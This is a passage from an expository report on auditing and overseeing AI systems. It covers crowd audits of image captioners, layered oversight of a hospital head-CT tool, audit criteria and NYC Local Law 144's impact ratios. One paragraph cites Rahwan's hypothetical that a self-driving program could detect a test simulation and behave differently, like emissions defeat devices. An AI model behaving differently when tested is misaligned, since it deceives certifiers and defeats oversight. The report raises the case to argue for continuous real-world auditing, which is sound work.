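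Whenever this process loops back, it returns to recruitment. That makes sense when the crowd has the wrong mix of people, but not when the task is flawed. If the instructions were so vague that workers flagged captions for bad grammar, new workers would probably do the same. The overseers would need to return to preparation and rewrite the task, a step that Kyriakou and Otterbacher don't include.

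### What can change, and when to run it

Kyriakou and Otterbacher call the process modular because overseers can replace five parts of it and keep the phases. Suppose a hospital wanted to audit software that describes photographs of skin conditions:

- The domain would change from hiring to medicine, and with it the kinds of harm to look for.
- Doctors would join the crowd, because lay people can't tell whether a description is medically sound.
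- The technical strategy might change. The hospital could run the software on its own computers instead of querying it over the internet, or choose another method of auditing.
- Medical and patient privacy rules would replace employment law in the contract.
- Among the diversity factors, experience of skin disease might replace experience of hiring.

The process shows overseers which choices they face but gives little help in making them. For example, Kyriakou and Otterbacher leave the question of which diversity factors matter in banking to later research. Two hospitals could therefore follow the process faithfully and recruit very different crowds.

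Overseers can run the process before, during and after a system's development. The captioning audit takes place before development, when rejecting a supplier is still easy. During development, the company could use the same phases to check the functions it has built, such as the one that ranks candidates. After development, it would first test a nearly complete version in realistic conditions and then keep monitoring the system in use, since new data and users can change how it behaves. The captioning supplier might also update its model, which would make the results of the first audit out of date.

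Rahwan gives another reason to continue auditing after launch. Some carmakers fitted "defeat devices", which let a car pass the official emissions test but pollute more on the road. A self-driving program could similarly detect a simulation, perhaps because it contained far more ethical dilemmas than ordinary traffic, and drive differently. Rahwan therefore wants auditors to examine systems continuously under real conditions as well as at certification.

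### KeepA(n)I, a platform for auditing image taggers

Otterbacher has also worked on software for this kind of audit. *KeepA(n)I* (Christoforou, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for examining image taggers, which are programs that attach descriptive words to pictures. Users can ask a crowd descriptive questions about which stereotypes people observe in the tags, and normative questions about whether people find them acceptable in the intended context.

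Keeping the two apart helps because a lack of complaints can mean either that people missed a stereotype or that they noticed it and didn't mind. In the captioning example, the overseers couldn't tell which of these explained why nobody objected to "businessman". Context also matters, since a crowd might accept the tag "attractive" in a dating app but reject it in software that screens job applicants.

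In an interview, Fast Forward's *KeepA(n)I*, Otterbacher gives the simpler example of a tagger that labels pictures of women "nurse" more often than "doctor". Most research on fair machine learning measures how a system's results differ between groups or individuals, whereas this project concentrates on how the results express stereotypes. A talk abstract, University of Trento's *The KeepA(n)I Project*, adds that crowdsourcing lets evaluations of social norms vary across cultures, contexts and time.

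An earlier platform, *OpenTag* (2020), had already combined an audit with a crowd. Users could upload a picture and compare the tags that several services gave it, while researchers studied how people perceived the taggers. Cyprus's Research and Innovation Foundation funded KeepA(n)I with €200,000. The project ended on 30 June 2024, and the team showed a prototype to stakeholders on 22 July, as reported in Open University of Cyprus' *KeepA(n)I Project Successfully Concludes*.

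The 2025 paper explains through a use case how various stakeholders could benefit from the platform, but a use case can't show how many stereotypes a crowd would miss. Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues (2024) came closer to answering that question when they evaluated a crowdsourcing method for finding stereotypes in people's annotations of photos of other people. They used both fixed-choice answers and free tags. However, those annotations came from people, and KeepA(n)I is for auditing tags from software, so good results on the first task wouldn't guarantee good results on the second.

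### Objections

Kyriakou and Otterbacher present a concept and acknowledge that they did not investigate whether it reduces bias or works at scale, leaving both questions to future research. The process may be harder to scale than the low price of microtasks suggests. Workers can judge captions in parallel, so ten times as many photos cost about ten times as much. But the overseers also have to read the comments, and in the captioning example's repeat audit, the same five people would receive comments from 16,000 judgements.

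Kyriakou and Otterbacher agree that a paid crowd also can't stand in fully for society, and offer diversity management as an approximation. They acknowledge that no list of diversity factors can be complete, and that platforms may have few workers in some regions, an uneven mix of ages and genders, or no record of workers' socioeconomic status. They suggest using several platforms at once, and expect researchers to find a core set of factors that matter in most settings. This would make the crowd's opinions more varied, but 80 people's judgments of captions still wouldn't establish that job candidates had consented to anything. Workers may also share the stereotypes they are supposed to detect. The 2024 study of photo annotations starts from the observation that AI systems often reflect stereotypes that people expressed in the data.

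The crowd is more convincing as a way to discover problems than as a source of legitimacy. One worker's comment is enough to raise a question that five overseers might never have considered, such as how a recruiter would read "security guard", even if the crowd doesn't represent anyone.

The developer's control over the process is a more serious weakness. Developers help to write the contract, choose the photos and the crowd, judge when the evidence is sufficient, and decide how to respond to it. A company that wants to pass can keep recruiting new crowds until one approves. Suppose a biased service has a 30% chance of passing with any one crowd. If the company can try three separate crowds and keep the best result, that chance rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

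Kyriakou and Otterbacher say they focused on developers to keep the description manageable, and that governments and other organisations could use the process too. But they expect such organisations to ask a developer for a tailored version, which may bring back some of the dependence. Choosing the metrics during preparation, as they recommend, offers some protection. Overseers could add more by also fixing the number of rounds in advance and reporting every round.

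Companies may not want to use the process. Kyriakou and Otterbacher expect some to fear disclosing intellectual property, to do only what the law requires, or to resist a more rigorous standard. They hope that greater awareness and better incentives will help, but leave finding them to future work. They also argue that the process fits existing software practices, supports legal compliance and gives developers more confidence in components they buy. The last benefit is probably the most persuasive. A company choosing a captioning service wants to know about its faults before signing a contract and can decline to sign if the results are bad. The supplier has much less reason to pay people to look for those faults.

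## Dividing oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers

A crowd audit ends when the overseers decide what to do about the system. After that, somebody has to watch the system in daily use, notice when it starts to fail and be able to switch it off. Gaube and colleagues propose a framework for organising this continuing work. It came out of a week-long seminar on human oversight of AI, held in summer 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, with 29 researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law.

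Under one definition, human oversight is deliberate human work intended to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to a sufficient degree. One or more people, possibly in different organisations, monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

This test measures results, whereas Sterz and colleagues look at whether the overseer has the power, knowledge, self-control and intentions to act. An organisation can't pass it just by appointing well-qualified people. But it is also harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how much harm would have happened without the oversight.

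The definition doesn't specify what counts as "sufficient". According to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the seminar's legal working group concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement that legal criteria alone can't supply. Another working group described oversight as the last layer of protection and heavily dependent on the other safeguards. In that group's view, training and good screen design make oversight possible but are not oversight themselves.

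### Architecture and process

One of Gaube and colleagues' main examples is a hospital tool that checks head CT scans for fresh bleeding. It highlights suspicious regions, gives a probability of bleeding and can move urgent-looking scans up the queue. A radiologist then reads the scan and signs the report. A missed bleed can delay surgery, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

The framework separates the architecture of oversight from its process. The architecture is a static map with two layers. The task layer contains scan reading, the tool, its users and the hospital's rules. The oversight layer contains the work of overseeing the task layer, the people assigned to that work, any technology that helps them and the organisation around them.

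Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. For example, if the tool marks a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed, the radiologist notices the mistake, judges that it could lead to harmful treatment, decides to override the tool and corrects the report. Each intervention changes the task layer, so the overseers then go back to monitoring it.

A hospital can divide oversight into the right layers and still have no process for carrying it out. For example, it might appoint a safety officer and pay for a dashboard that nobody opens.

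The radiologist belongs to both layers, because the framework describes roles and one person can fill several. She uses the tool to read scans and oversees it when she checks its output. Since no report goes out without her signature, she is also a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, which is one reason for others to review her decisions alongside the tool's.

### From one report to the whole system

Gaube and colleagues therefore divide the oversight layer into at least three: real-time, systemic and compliance. Each has its own people, information and powers.

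Real-time oversight deals with one patient at a time. The radiologist sees the scan, the tool's output, earlier scans and the clinical notes. She can override the tool, ask for a second opinion or alert the stroke team before a wrong report can do harm. But she can't repair the tool, which will also process the next patient's scan. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact. Developers may have to build limits into those systems before anyone uses them.

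In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety officers and system designers look for patterns across patients. Weekly or monthly, and after any incident or software update, they review alert rates, disagreements between radiologists and the tool, incident reports and processing times.

A safety officer can see patterns that a single radiologist can't. Suppose ten radiologists read the scans of 100 patients with bleeds in a month, and 20 of those patients have recently had brain surgery. The tool misses ten bleeds, eight of them in the surgical patients. Each radiologist comes across about one miss, which is no cause for alarm. The safety officer has all ten misses in one list and can work out that the tool missed 40% of the bleeds after surgery and 2.5% of the others.

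The clinical lead then suspends the tool for patients who have had surgery, informs the hospital's digital health team and reports the problem to the vendor. Systemic overseers can also change things other than the software, such as staff training or the order in which radiologists read scans. Gaube and colleagues list retraining the model as a systemic intervention too, but a hospital that bought its tool will usually depend on the vendor for that.

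Compliance oversight checks whether the system complies with laws and contracts and is used only for the purposes regulators approved. The overseers may be regulators, accreditation bodies or the hospital's own compliance officers. They learn of problems from audits, reports of serious incidents, negligence claims and the other two layers. In the example, a regulator would ask whether the tool's approval covered patients who had recently had surgery. It could restrict or withdraw the approval, or require the vendor to retrain the model, and its decision would affect every hospital using the tool.

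The framework is inconsistent about how fast the compliance layer works. In its general description, compliance overseers monitor in real time, but in the head-CT case they rely on periodic audits and notifications. The standard it applies, rather than its speed, seems to distinguish this layer.

### How a problem moves between layers

A radiologist who corrects a report protects her patient, but the safety officer learns nothing unless the hospital records the disagreement. A busy radiologist has little reason to spend time recording it, since her patient is already safe. An organisation can therefore have good real-time oversight while its systemic overseers have no data.

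Even complete records of corrections contain only the errors that radiologists caught. If the radiologists also overlooked three of the ten bleeds, the safety officer's list has seven entries. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for UK hospitals, recommends regular audits of the tool's output against a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's eventual outcome. The guidance also accepts the radiologist's report as a reference, but an audit against that report would repeat the radiologist's mistakes.

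Information also has to go back to the people using the tool. Once the clinical lead has suspended it for surgical patients, radiologists need to know that it is no longer checking those patients' scans, so a missing flag doesn't mean a scan is clear.

More layers also mean more people who may assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. Gaube and colleagues list this diffusion of responsibility among the risks of systemic oversight. The Royal College of Radiologists wants each department to make one person responsible for monitoring, with regular reports to the clinical director.

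Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists covers other parts of the systemic and compliance layers. Regulations that took effect in October 2024 already require healthcare providers to list the software that helps them interpret images made with ionising radiation, including each program's current version. The College suggests extending the list to all AI medical devices. It also tells departments to track how often staff and the AI disagree, compare results across scanners and watch for changes in the patients they treat. If an incident harms a patient or nearly does, staff should report it to the UK's medical devices regulator whether or not the vendor is involved. A national registry lets hospitals find others with the same tool and compare findings, which helps when an error is too rare for one hospital to recognise as a pattern.

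### What overseers need in order to monitor and intervene

Gaube and colleagues give three preconditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. These preconditions build on the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but a hospital can check them separately for each layer of oversight. It may find, for example, that its radiologists meet them but its safety officer doesn't.

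First, the relevant information must be available in time. For example, a technical fault may prevent a scan from reaching the tool's server. If the radiologist's screen looks the same as when the tool has found no bleed, she can't know that the tool never checked the scan.

Hospitals can rarely look inside a commercial AI tool to see how certain its output is. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate this from outside. Five other models analyze the same head scan, and the share that agree with the main tool is the confidence score. In a test on nearly 3,000 imaging studies, warnings based on this score consistently improved accuracy when the main tool reported a bleed. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the gains.

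Suppose the tool calls 1,000 scans clear and five of them contain a bleed. A monitor that flags four of those five, but also 5% of the truly clear scans, gives about 50 false alarms for four useful warnings. Fang and colleagues also found that their monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital that installs one has a second system to oversee.

Overseers must also notice the information. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a real warning from background noise. Badly designed screens and constant alerts make this harder.

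Then they have to correctly interpret what they notice. A radiologist has to know that a high probability score may mean little when the patient moved during the scan. The safety officer has to tell a fault in the tool from a month of bad luck.

To intervene, overseers need the authority, skill and willingness to act. They must understand the situation correctly and coordinate with anyone who shares the job. The action must also be feasible. A clinical lead may have the authority to suspend the tool entirely, but if the department relies on it to find urgent scans in a long queue, suspension could delay treatment for other patients. Suspending it only for surgical patients prevents most of the misses in the example with much less disruption.

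### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to succeed. The least demanding is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the head-CT tool breaks down, radiologists read the scans without it. They have to know that it has broken down and still be able to read scans well on their own. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, so reading scans unaided may become harder with time.

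Error detection requires people to recognise inadequate outputs while the system appears to be working, and to decide whether to override them. Synergy is harder still, because overseers must correct wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged well enough that people and the system together perform better than either would alone.

A hospital can do well at error detection and still get no accuracy benefit from its tool. Suppose that on 1,000 scans the tool alone would make 60 errors and the radiologists alone would make 50. Working with the tool, the radiologists correct 40 of its 60 errors but also overrule it on 35 scans that it had read correctly. That leaves 20 + 35 = 55 errors, five more than the radiologists would have made alone. The hospital might reasonably keep the tool if it gets urgent scans read sooner, but it should know that the tool is improving speed rather than accuracy.

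### The documentation template

The framework includes a template for organisations to record their arrangements. The examples here come from the head-CT case and cover only the systemic layer, as an illustration of all three layers.

| Part | Field | What users describe | Head-CT example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task layer | Task | Goals, risks and outcomes | Find bleeds quickly and accurately |
| | AI system | Functions, inputs, outputs, autonomy and known failures | Scores scans, but is less reliable after surgery |
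| | People | Skills, discretion, duties and intentions | Radiologists, who may ignore the tool |
| | Organisation | Reporting lines, rules and procedures | Emergency stroke procedures |
| Oversight layer | Oversight task | Purpose, goals, outcomes and the risks of oversight itself | Find recurring errors before staff come to see them as normal |
| | Technology (optional) | Functions, signals, connections and possible failures | A dashboard, whose averages may hide serious errors |
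| | Personnel | Skills, authority, responsibilities and intentions | Senior staff who can suspend the tool |
| | Organisation | Team structure, governance, reporting and constraints | An AI committee that depends on the vendor |
| Process | Monitor | Signals, their interpretation and how often to check | Disagreements, reviewed weekly or monthly |
| | Assess risk | How overseers judge a risk | By scale, persistence and effect on patients |
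| | Decide | Rules or judgement, and what to record | A safety board gives written reasons |
| | Intervene | Possible actions and their timing | Limit the tool's use or have it retrained |

Users fill in the four task fields once and the other eight for each of the three oversight layers, so a full template has 28 entries. They may leave out any layer that is irrelevant or outside their responsibility. This keeps the work manageable, but a vendor and a hospital could each complete their own part and both leave the same layer blank.

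Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for head-CT scans, hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, though the insulin case has no compliance layer. They report that the exercise clarified who was responsible for what and revealed risks they might otherwise have overlooked. The four cases test the template's usability but do not show whether it reduces harm. The usability test is also limited, because the people who filled in the template were co-authors of the framework and experts in the relevant fields. A hospital manager new to the framework might find the template much harder to use.

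A completed template can also leave the difficult decisions unresolved. For example, the head-CT case lists clusters of disagreement as a warning sign but includes no threshold for how many disagreements would require the safety team to act.

### Combining the layers with a crowd audit

Kyriakou and Otterbacher's five phases organise a single investigation, with a question, a budget, a crowd and an end. They want developers to repeat the investigation after launch, but the phases do not assign anyone responsibilities between rounds. Gaube and colleagues make particular people responsible for continuous monitoring, with agreed powers to act, but say much less about how to investigate thoroughly when those people suspect a problem.

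A crowd audit could therefore be one of the systemic layer's monitoring methods. Lay people can't tell a bleed from a calcium deposit, but the head-CT tool can also draft reports, and patients may be good judges of whether a draft is frightening or confusing. A dashboard of alert rates wouldn't capture those judgements. If the hospital let patients read their reports and complaints started to rise, the safety officer could commission a crowd audit of a few hundred drafts. If the results were bad, the clinical lead would have the authority to switch off the drafting function.

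The compliance layer could also make it harder for a developer to keep recruiting crowds until one approves, because a regulator could require a report on every round.

Neither proposal gives affected people a right to help set the terms. In the head-CT case, patients appear mainly as people who may be harmed by the tool and may later bring a claim.

Both proposals also leave open how much risk is acceptable. Most clinical leads would suspend a tool that missed 40% of bleeds after surgery. The decision would be harder if the tool missed 8%, radiologists working alone missed 6%, and the tool saved each urgent patient 20 minutes. Even if the safety officer had all the right information and the clinical lead had all the necessary authority, they would still need a standard for deciding whether to keep using it.

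## Setting the standard the system is judged against

Standards usually begin as broad concerns. For example, people may worry that a program for screening job applicants is unfair to women. An auditor can't test that worry as it stands, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same results were unfair. The auditor needs an audit criterion, which is a statement precise enough for auditors to determine whether a system meets it.

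### From a concern to a criterion

To turn the worry about the screening program into a criterion, the overseers have to settle five things:

- The harm is that qualified applicants lose the chance of an interview.
- The people affected are women who apply for the company's warehouse jobs.
- The comparison is with men who apply for the same jobs in the same year.
- The measure is the share of each group that the program recommends for interview.
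- The threshold is four-fifths, so the women's share must be at least 80% of the men's.

Anyone with a year of records can check the result with a calculator, but each choice made in setting the standard affects what the auditor will find. Bandy describes an audit of face-analysis software in which one product, Face++, had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Auditors who compared only men with women, or only lighter skin with darker skin, would have averaged across the other trait and found a smaller gap.

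The baseline is often the hardest choice to defend. Bandy says an audit needs a compelling one that answers the question "compared to what?" One group of auditors searched Google Images for the names of occupations, compared the share of women in the results with official US employment figures, and found that the images exaggerated existing gender differences. This baseline raises the same problem as Microsoft's chief-executive example, because results that exactly reproduced an unequal workforce would pass. Bandy argues that a baseline can also come from a theory of justice. Researchers at LinkedIn started from equality of opportunity when they examined the site's search tool for recruiters. Their revised ranking gave gender-representative results for 95% of searches, up from 50%.

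Auditors should choose the measure before they see the results. Bandy warns that auditors can almost always find some metric that suggests discrimination, and that companies can find one that suggests equal treatment. Trying measures until one gives the desired result has the same effect as recruiting new crowds until one approves.

### Collecting concerns with an ethical matrix

Overseers who start from the data they happen to have may never consider some of the harms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends first asking affected communities and experts in the field, in non-technical discussions, who could be harmed and how. One tool for this is the ethical matrix, which adapts a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. It is a grid with stakeholders down the side and concerns across the top. For the screening program, part of it might look like this:

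| Stakeholder | Wrong decisions | Unequal treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | A good candidate gets no interview | Women or older people get fewer interviews | The program analyses a video filmed in the applicant's home |
| Recruiters | Weak candidates fill the shortlist | Recruiters have to defend rankings they can't explain | Managers can see how often each recruiter overrules the program |
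| Employer | Jobs stay empty | Rejected applicants sue | Hackers steal applicants' records |

The overseers could draw a criterion from each cell. They might have records of applicants' sex but not their age, and the matrix would show that they need to collect more data. They would also need a new matrix if the company began using the program for promotions, since MIT Sloan Management Review advises considering each use of an algorithm separately.

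The matrix lists concerns such as a lawsuit against the employer and an applicant's lost interview without ranking them, so somebody still has to decide which matter most.

### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) model their audits on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant checks a company's statements against accepted standards and gives an opinion that investors can use. In their "criterion audit", an independent auditor determines whether a system meets every criterion in a public set drawn from a law or another agreed standard. They want auditors to have standardised training and accreditation, and to publish at least part of their results.

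The auditor begins by learning how the system works. The company submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor decides whether the evidence would be good enough if it were true. The auditor then checks whether it is true, perhaps by watching the company's staff rerun a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report showing which criteria the system met and certifies that it passed or failed.

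Under this procedure, the company does its own testing and the auditor verifies it. Lam and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an auditor who ran the tests would have to judge their own work. They concede that testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for a New York City law on hiring software. Eight cover differences in outcomes between groups, three cover whether someone at the company is responsible for the risk of bias, and three cover whether the company has assessed that risk. The law explicitly requires only an analysis of outcomes, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't judge that analysis without the other two parts. For example, a risk assessment might show that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor should then ask whether the company counted everyone on the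 list as a success or only those on the first page.

The criteria are supposed to let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion, yet several require an "appropriate" choice or a "sufficiently rigorous" assessment, and two auditors could disagree about what meets either standard. Lam and colleagues accept that auditors will need to use judgement, and they want auditors to be better trained.

A more basic limitation is that a criterion audit depends on the rule behind it. Lam and colleagues warn that laws, like general frameworks, can be too broad to force change or so restrictive that auditors only tick boxes. Their example is the New York law, which specifies in detail the ratios employers must disclose but doesn't require them to reduce bias. All six authors work for a company that sells audits under this law, which gives them practical experience but also, as they acknowledge, a business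 interest in wider auditing.

### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in November 2021 and took effect in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer who gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview could therefore fall outside the law.

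Employers who use a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates that they use the tool. In the notice, they must explain what the tool assesses and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit's central measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. Auditors calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

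US federal agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", generally treating a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example would have to select at least 32 women to reach that level. However, this is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law also doesn't require any action in response to an audit's results. An employer who publishes the ratio has met the audit requirement, whether it is 0.70 or 0.10. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency enforces the city's own. By contrast, auditors of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

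The ratio also does not account for sample size. It would still be 0.70 if the tool had selected 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, although chance would then be a much less plausible explanation for the difference. Lam and colleagues therefore include a test of statistical significance among their criteria.

Many tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference in the rates at which the employer interviews each group. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.15 and 0.05 and the ratio is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring differences across the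 whole range of scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

### What the published audits contain

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. An outsider can't tell an employer who is ignoring the law from one who has no covered tool, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

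Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though not all such software falls under the law.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study counted individual ratios rather than audits, which makes its finding that 96% were above 0.8 sound far more reassuring. It had 386 ratios from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so a 4% share of low ratios works out to roughly one per report. A company could truthfully advertise that nearly all of its ratios were above 0.8 while one group of applicants did much worse than the rest.

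Missing data makes even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change the ratios by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, its selection rate for women would be 36 ÷ 120 = 0.30 and the ratio would be 0.75. If it selected all 20, the rate would be 56 ÷ 120 = 0.47 and the ratio would be 1.17.

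Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues had the necessary figures could have been below 0.8. They recognise that this extreme case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits may reveal nothing about the employer who posts them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers who use the same tool, so an employer may rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Auditors may also use test data when there isn't enough real data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some audits a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even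 when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Enforcement up to 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, relying mainly on complaints. DLA Piper summarises a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

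This is partly because the department didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. A precise criterion is little help if the people applying it don't follow a procedure for checking whether it has been met. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff and asking companies to demonstrate their tools.

The department has since gained money, staff and a research division. In its November alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. Stricter enforcement could lead to more published audits, but the law would still not define what counts as passing one.

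### When a system passes but has the wrong goal

Even meeting a pass mark would not show that a tool chooses workers well. A program that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, but it would be useless to the employer. Other programs accurately predict the wrong thing.

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care, which a 2019 study in *Science* examined. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used it to estimate how much care the patient needed. But less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, as Ragnedda and Ruiu explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026). Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

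An auditor could easily have approved this system. Suppose a Black patient with five chronic conditions and a white patient with three will each cost $10,000 next year, and the algorithm predicts exactly that. The algorithm passes if the criterion is that predicted costs must match actual costs equally well for both groups, but it fails if the criterion is that patients with the same score must be equally sick. Both criteria are precise, and the auditor could apply either correctly.

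The choice affected many patients. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu's account of the study, Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for additional care, and would have made up an estimated 46.5% if selection had followed need more closely. The second figure does not come from a programme that a hospital actually ran.

When an audit begins after an institution has chosen the system's goal, it can lend authority to a political choice that has been turned into a technical target. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering", and it can happen even if nobody meant to hide anything. They propose adding a "power test" to existing reviews, which would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains and who bears the errors, and who can contest the result. The first question is the most useful in the health-care case because it would require the institution to name cost as a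 proxy for need and justify that choice. But the test has no threshold, and an institution could answer every question plausibly and change nothing. It would work better if someone had the authority to reject a poor answer.

### Who may set the standard

Somebody has to choose the goal, the harms to measure and the threshold. Under Rahwan's algorithmic social contract, all affected groups would agree on these, but in practice legislators and technical experts usually set them.

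Legislators have the strongest claim to authority because they can bind every employer in a city and voters can remove them. But companies may influence the laws. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped both Local Law 144's definition of the tools it covers and the law's lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age. A tool can therefore reject most older applicants without the required audit detecting it.

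Experts understand the measures better. A statistician would notice that the median is a poor cut-off for an employer who interviews only the top tenth of applicants. However, Lam and colleagues point out that experts disagree about how to define fairness, and that companies may shape technical standards to suit themselves. Expertise also doesn't settle where the threshold should be. Rahwan made the same point about engineers and road safety. If an employer selects 40 of 100 men, it must select at least 32 of 100 women if the threshold is 0.8, and at least 36 if it is 0.9.

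Affected people may know about harms that neither legislators nor experts have thought of. Patients who had struggled to get treatment, for example, could have said that low spending on someone's care doesn't mean they are healthy. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have standing to influence a system's goals before anyone uses it, and object that the EU's AI Act only encourages their participation "where appropriate". This is difficult in practice because affected people rarely form an organised group. Job applicants compete with one another, most don't know which software assessed them, and an organisation that speaks for some of them may overlook others.

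These strengths suggest dividing the work. Affected people should help choose the goal and list the harms, because they are most likely to notice what is missing. Elected representatives should set the threshold, because the threshold distributes losses among people who disagree. Experts should design the measures and show the other two groups how a bad system could score well on each one. For example, before New York adopted its rule for scoring tools, an expert could have shown the city a tool with an impact ratio of 1 when measured by the median but 0.33 on the employer's actual shortlist.

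## Choosing the people who judge

An employer can check an impact ratio with a calculator, but people have to judge whether a picture demeans disabled people, or whether a court may fairly hold a childhood offence against an adult. The answers may depend on which people the overseers choose.

### Five kinds of reviewer

Suppose a county court uses a risk score to help judges decide which defendants to release on bail before trial. The overseers could ask five kinds of reviewer to examine the score.

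| Reviewer | Sees what others miss | Can't judge alone | Cost | Interests they may share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert, such as a defence lawyer | How police and courts record charges | How the software weighs those charges | High fees and little spare time | Their profession's, and their side's in court |
| Technical auditor | Patterns across thousands of cases | Which patterns are unfair | High fees, plus access to data | Those of whoever pays for the audit |
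| Ordinary user, here a judge | How much the score counts in a short hearing | What detention does to a defendant's life | Time away from other work | Their own, in quick decisions that are easy to defend |
| Affected person | What an error leads to, such as a lost job | How common their experience is | Pay, support and the effort of finding them | Their own, in a more lenient or a stricter score |
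| Paid crowd worker | How outsiders react, in large numbers | Local practice and specialist questions | A few dollars per task | Those of the requester, who controls the pay |

These categories overlap, and useful knowledge can turn up in any of them. *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019) asked crowd workers which facts a program should use to predict reoffending. One worker pointed out that drunk driving is a felony in some states and a misdemeanour in others, so two men with the same history could get different scores for the same act. The argument persuaded the rest of the worker's group.

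Affected people are hardest to replace when the harm lies in what an output means. In eight focus groups reported in *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 disabled people found that image generators repeatedly reduced disabilities to stereotypes. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) followed this up by measuring how often particular things appeared in generated images. Nearly 100% of the images for the prompt "a person with a disability" showed a wheelchair. The researchers might not have known what to count without the focus groups, which were too small to measure that rate themselves.

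Counting the objects in an image also doesn't measure how prominent they are. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which disabled participants noticed that an assistive device was sometimes more visible than the person using it. Software that searches for wheelchairs would record a wheelchair whether or not it was more visible than its user.

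But affected people don't all want the same thing. A man awaiting trial benefits from a lenient score, while the person he allegedly assaulted may want a strict one.

### Visible and less visible diversity

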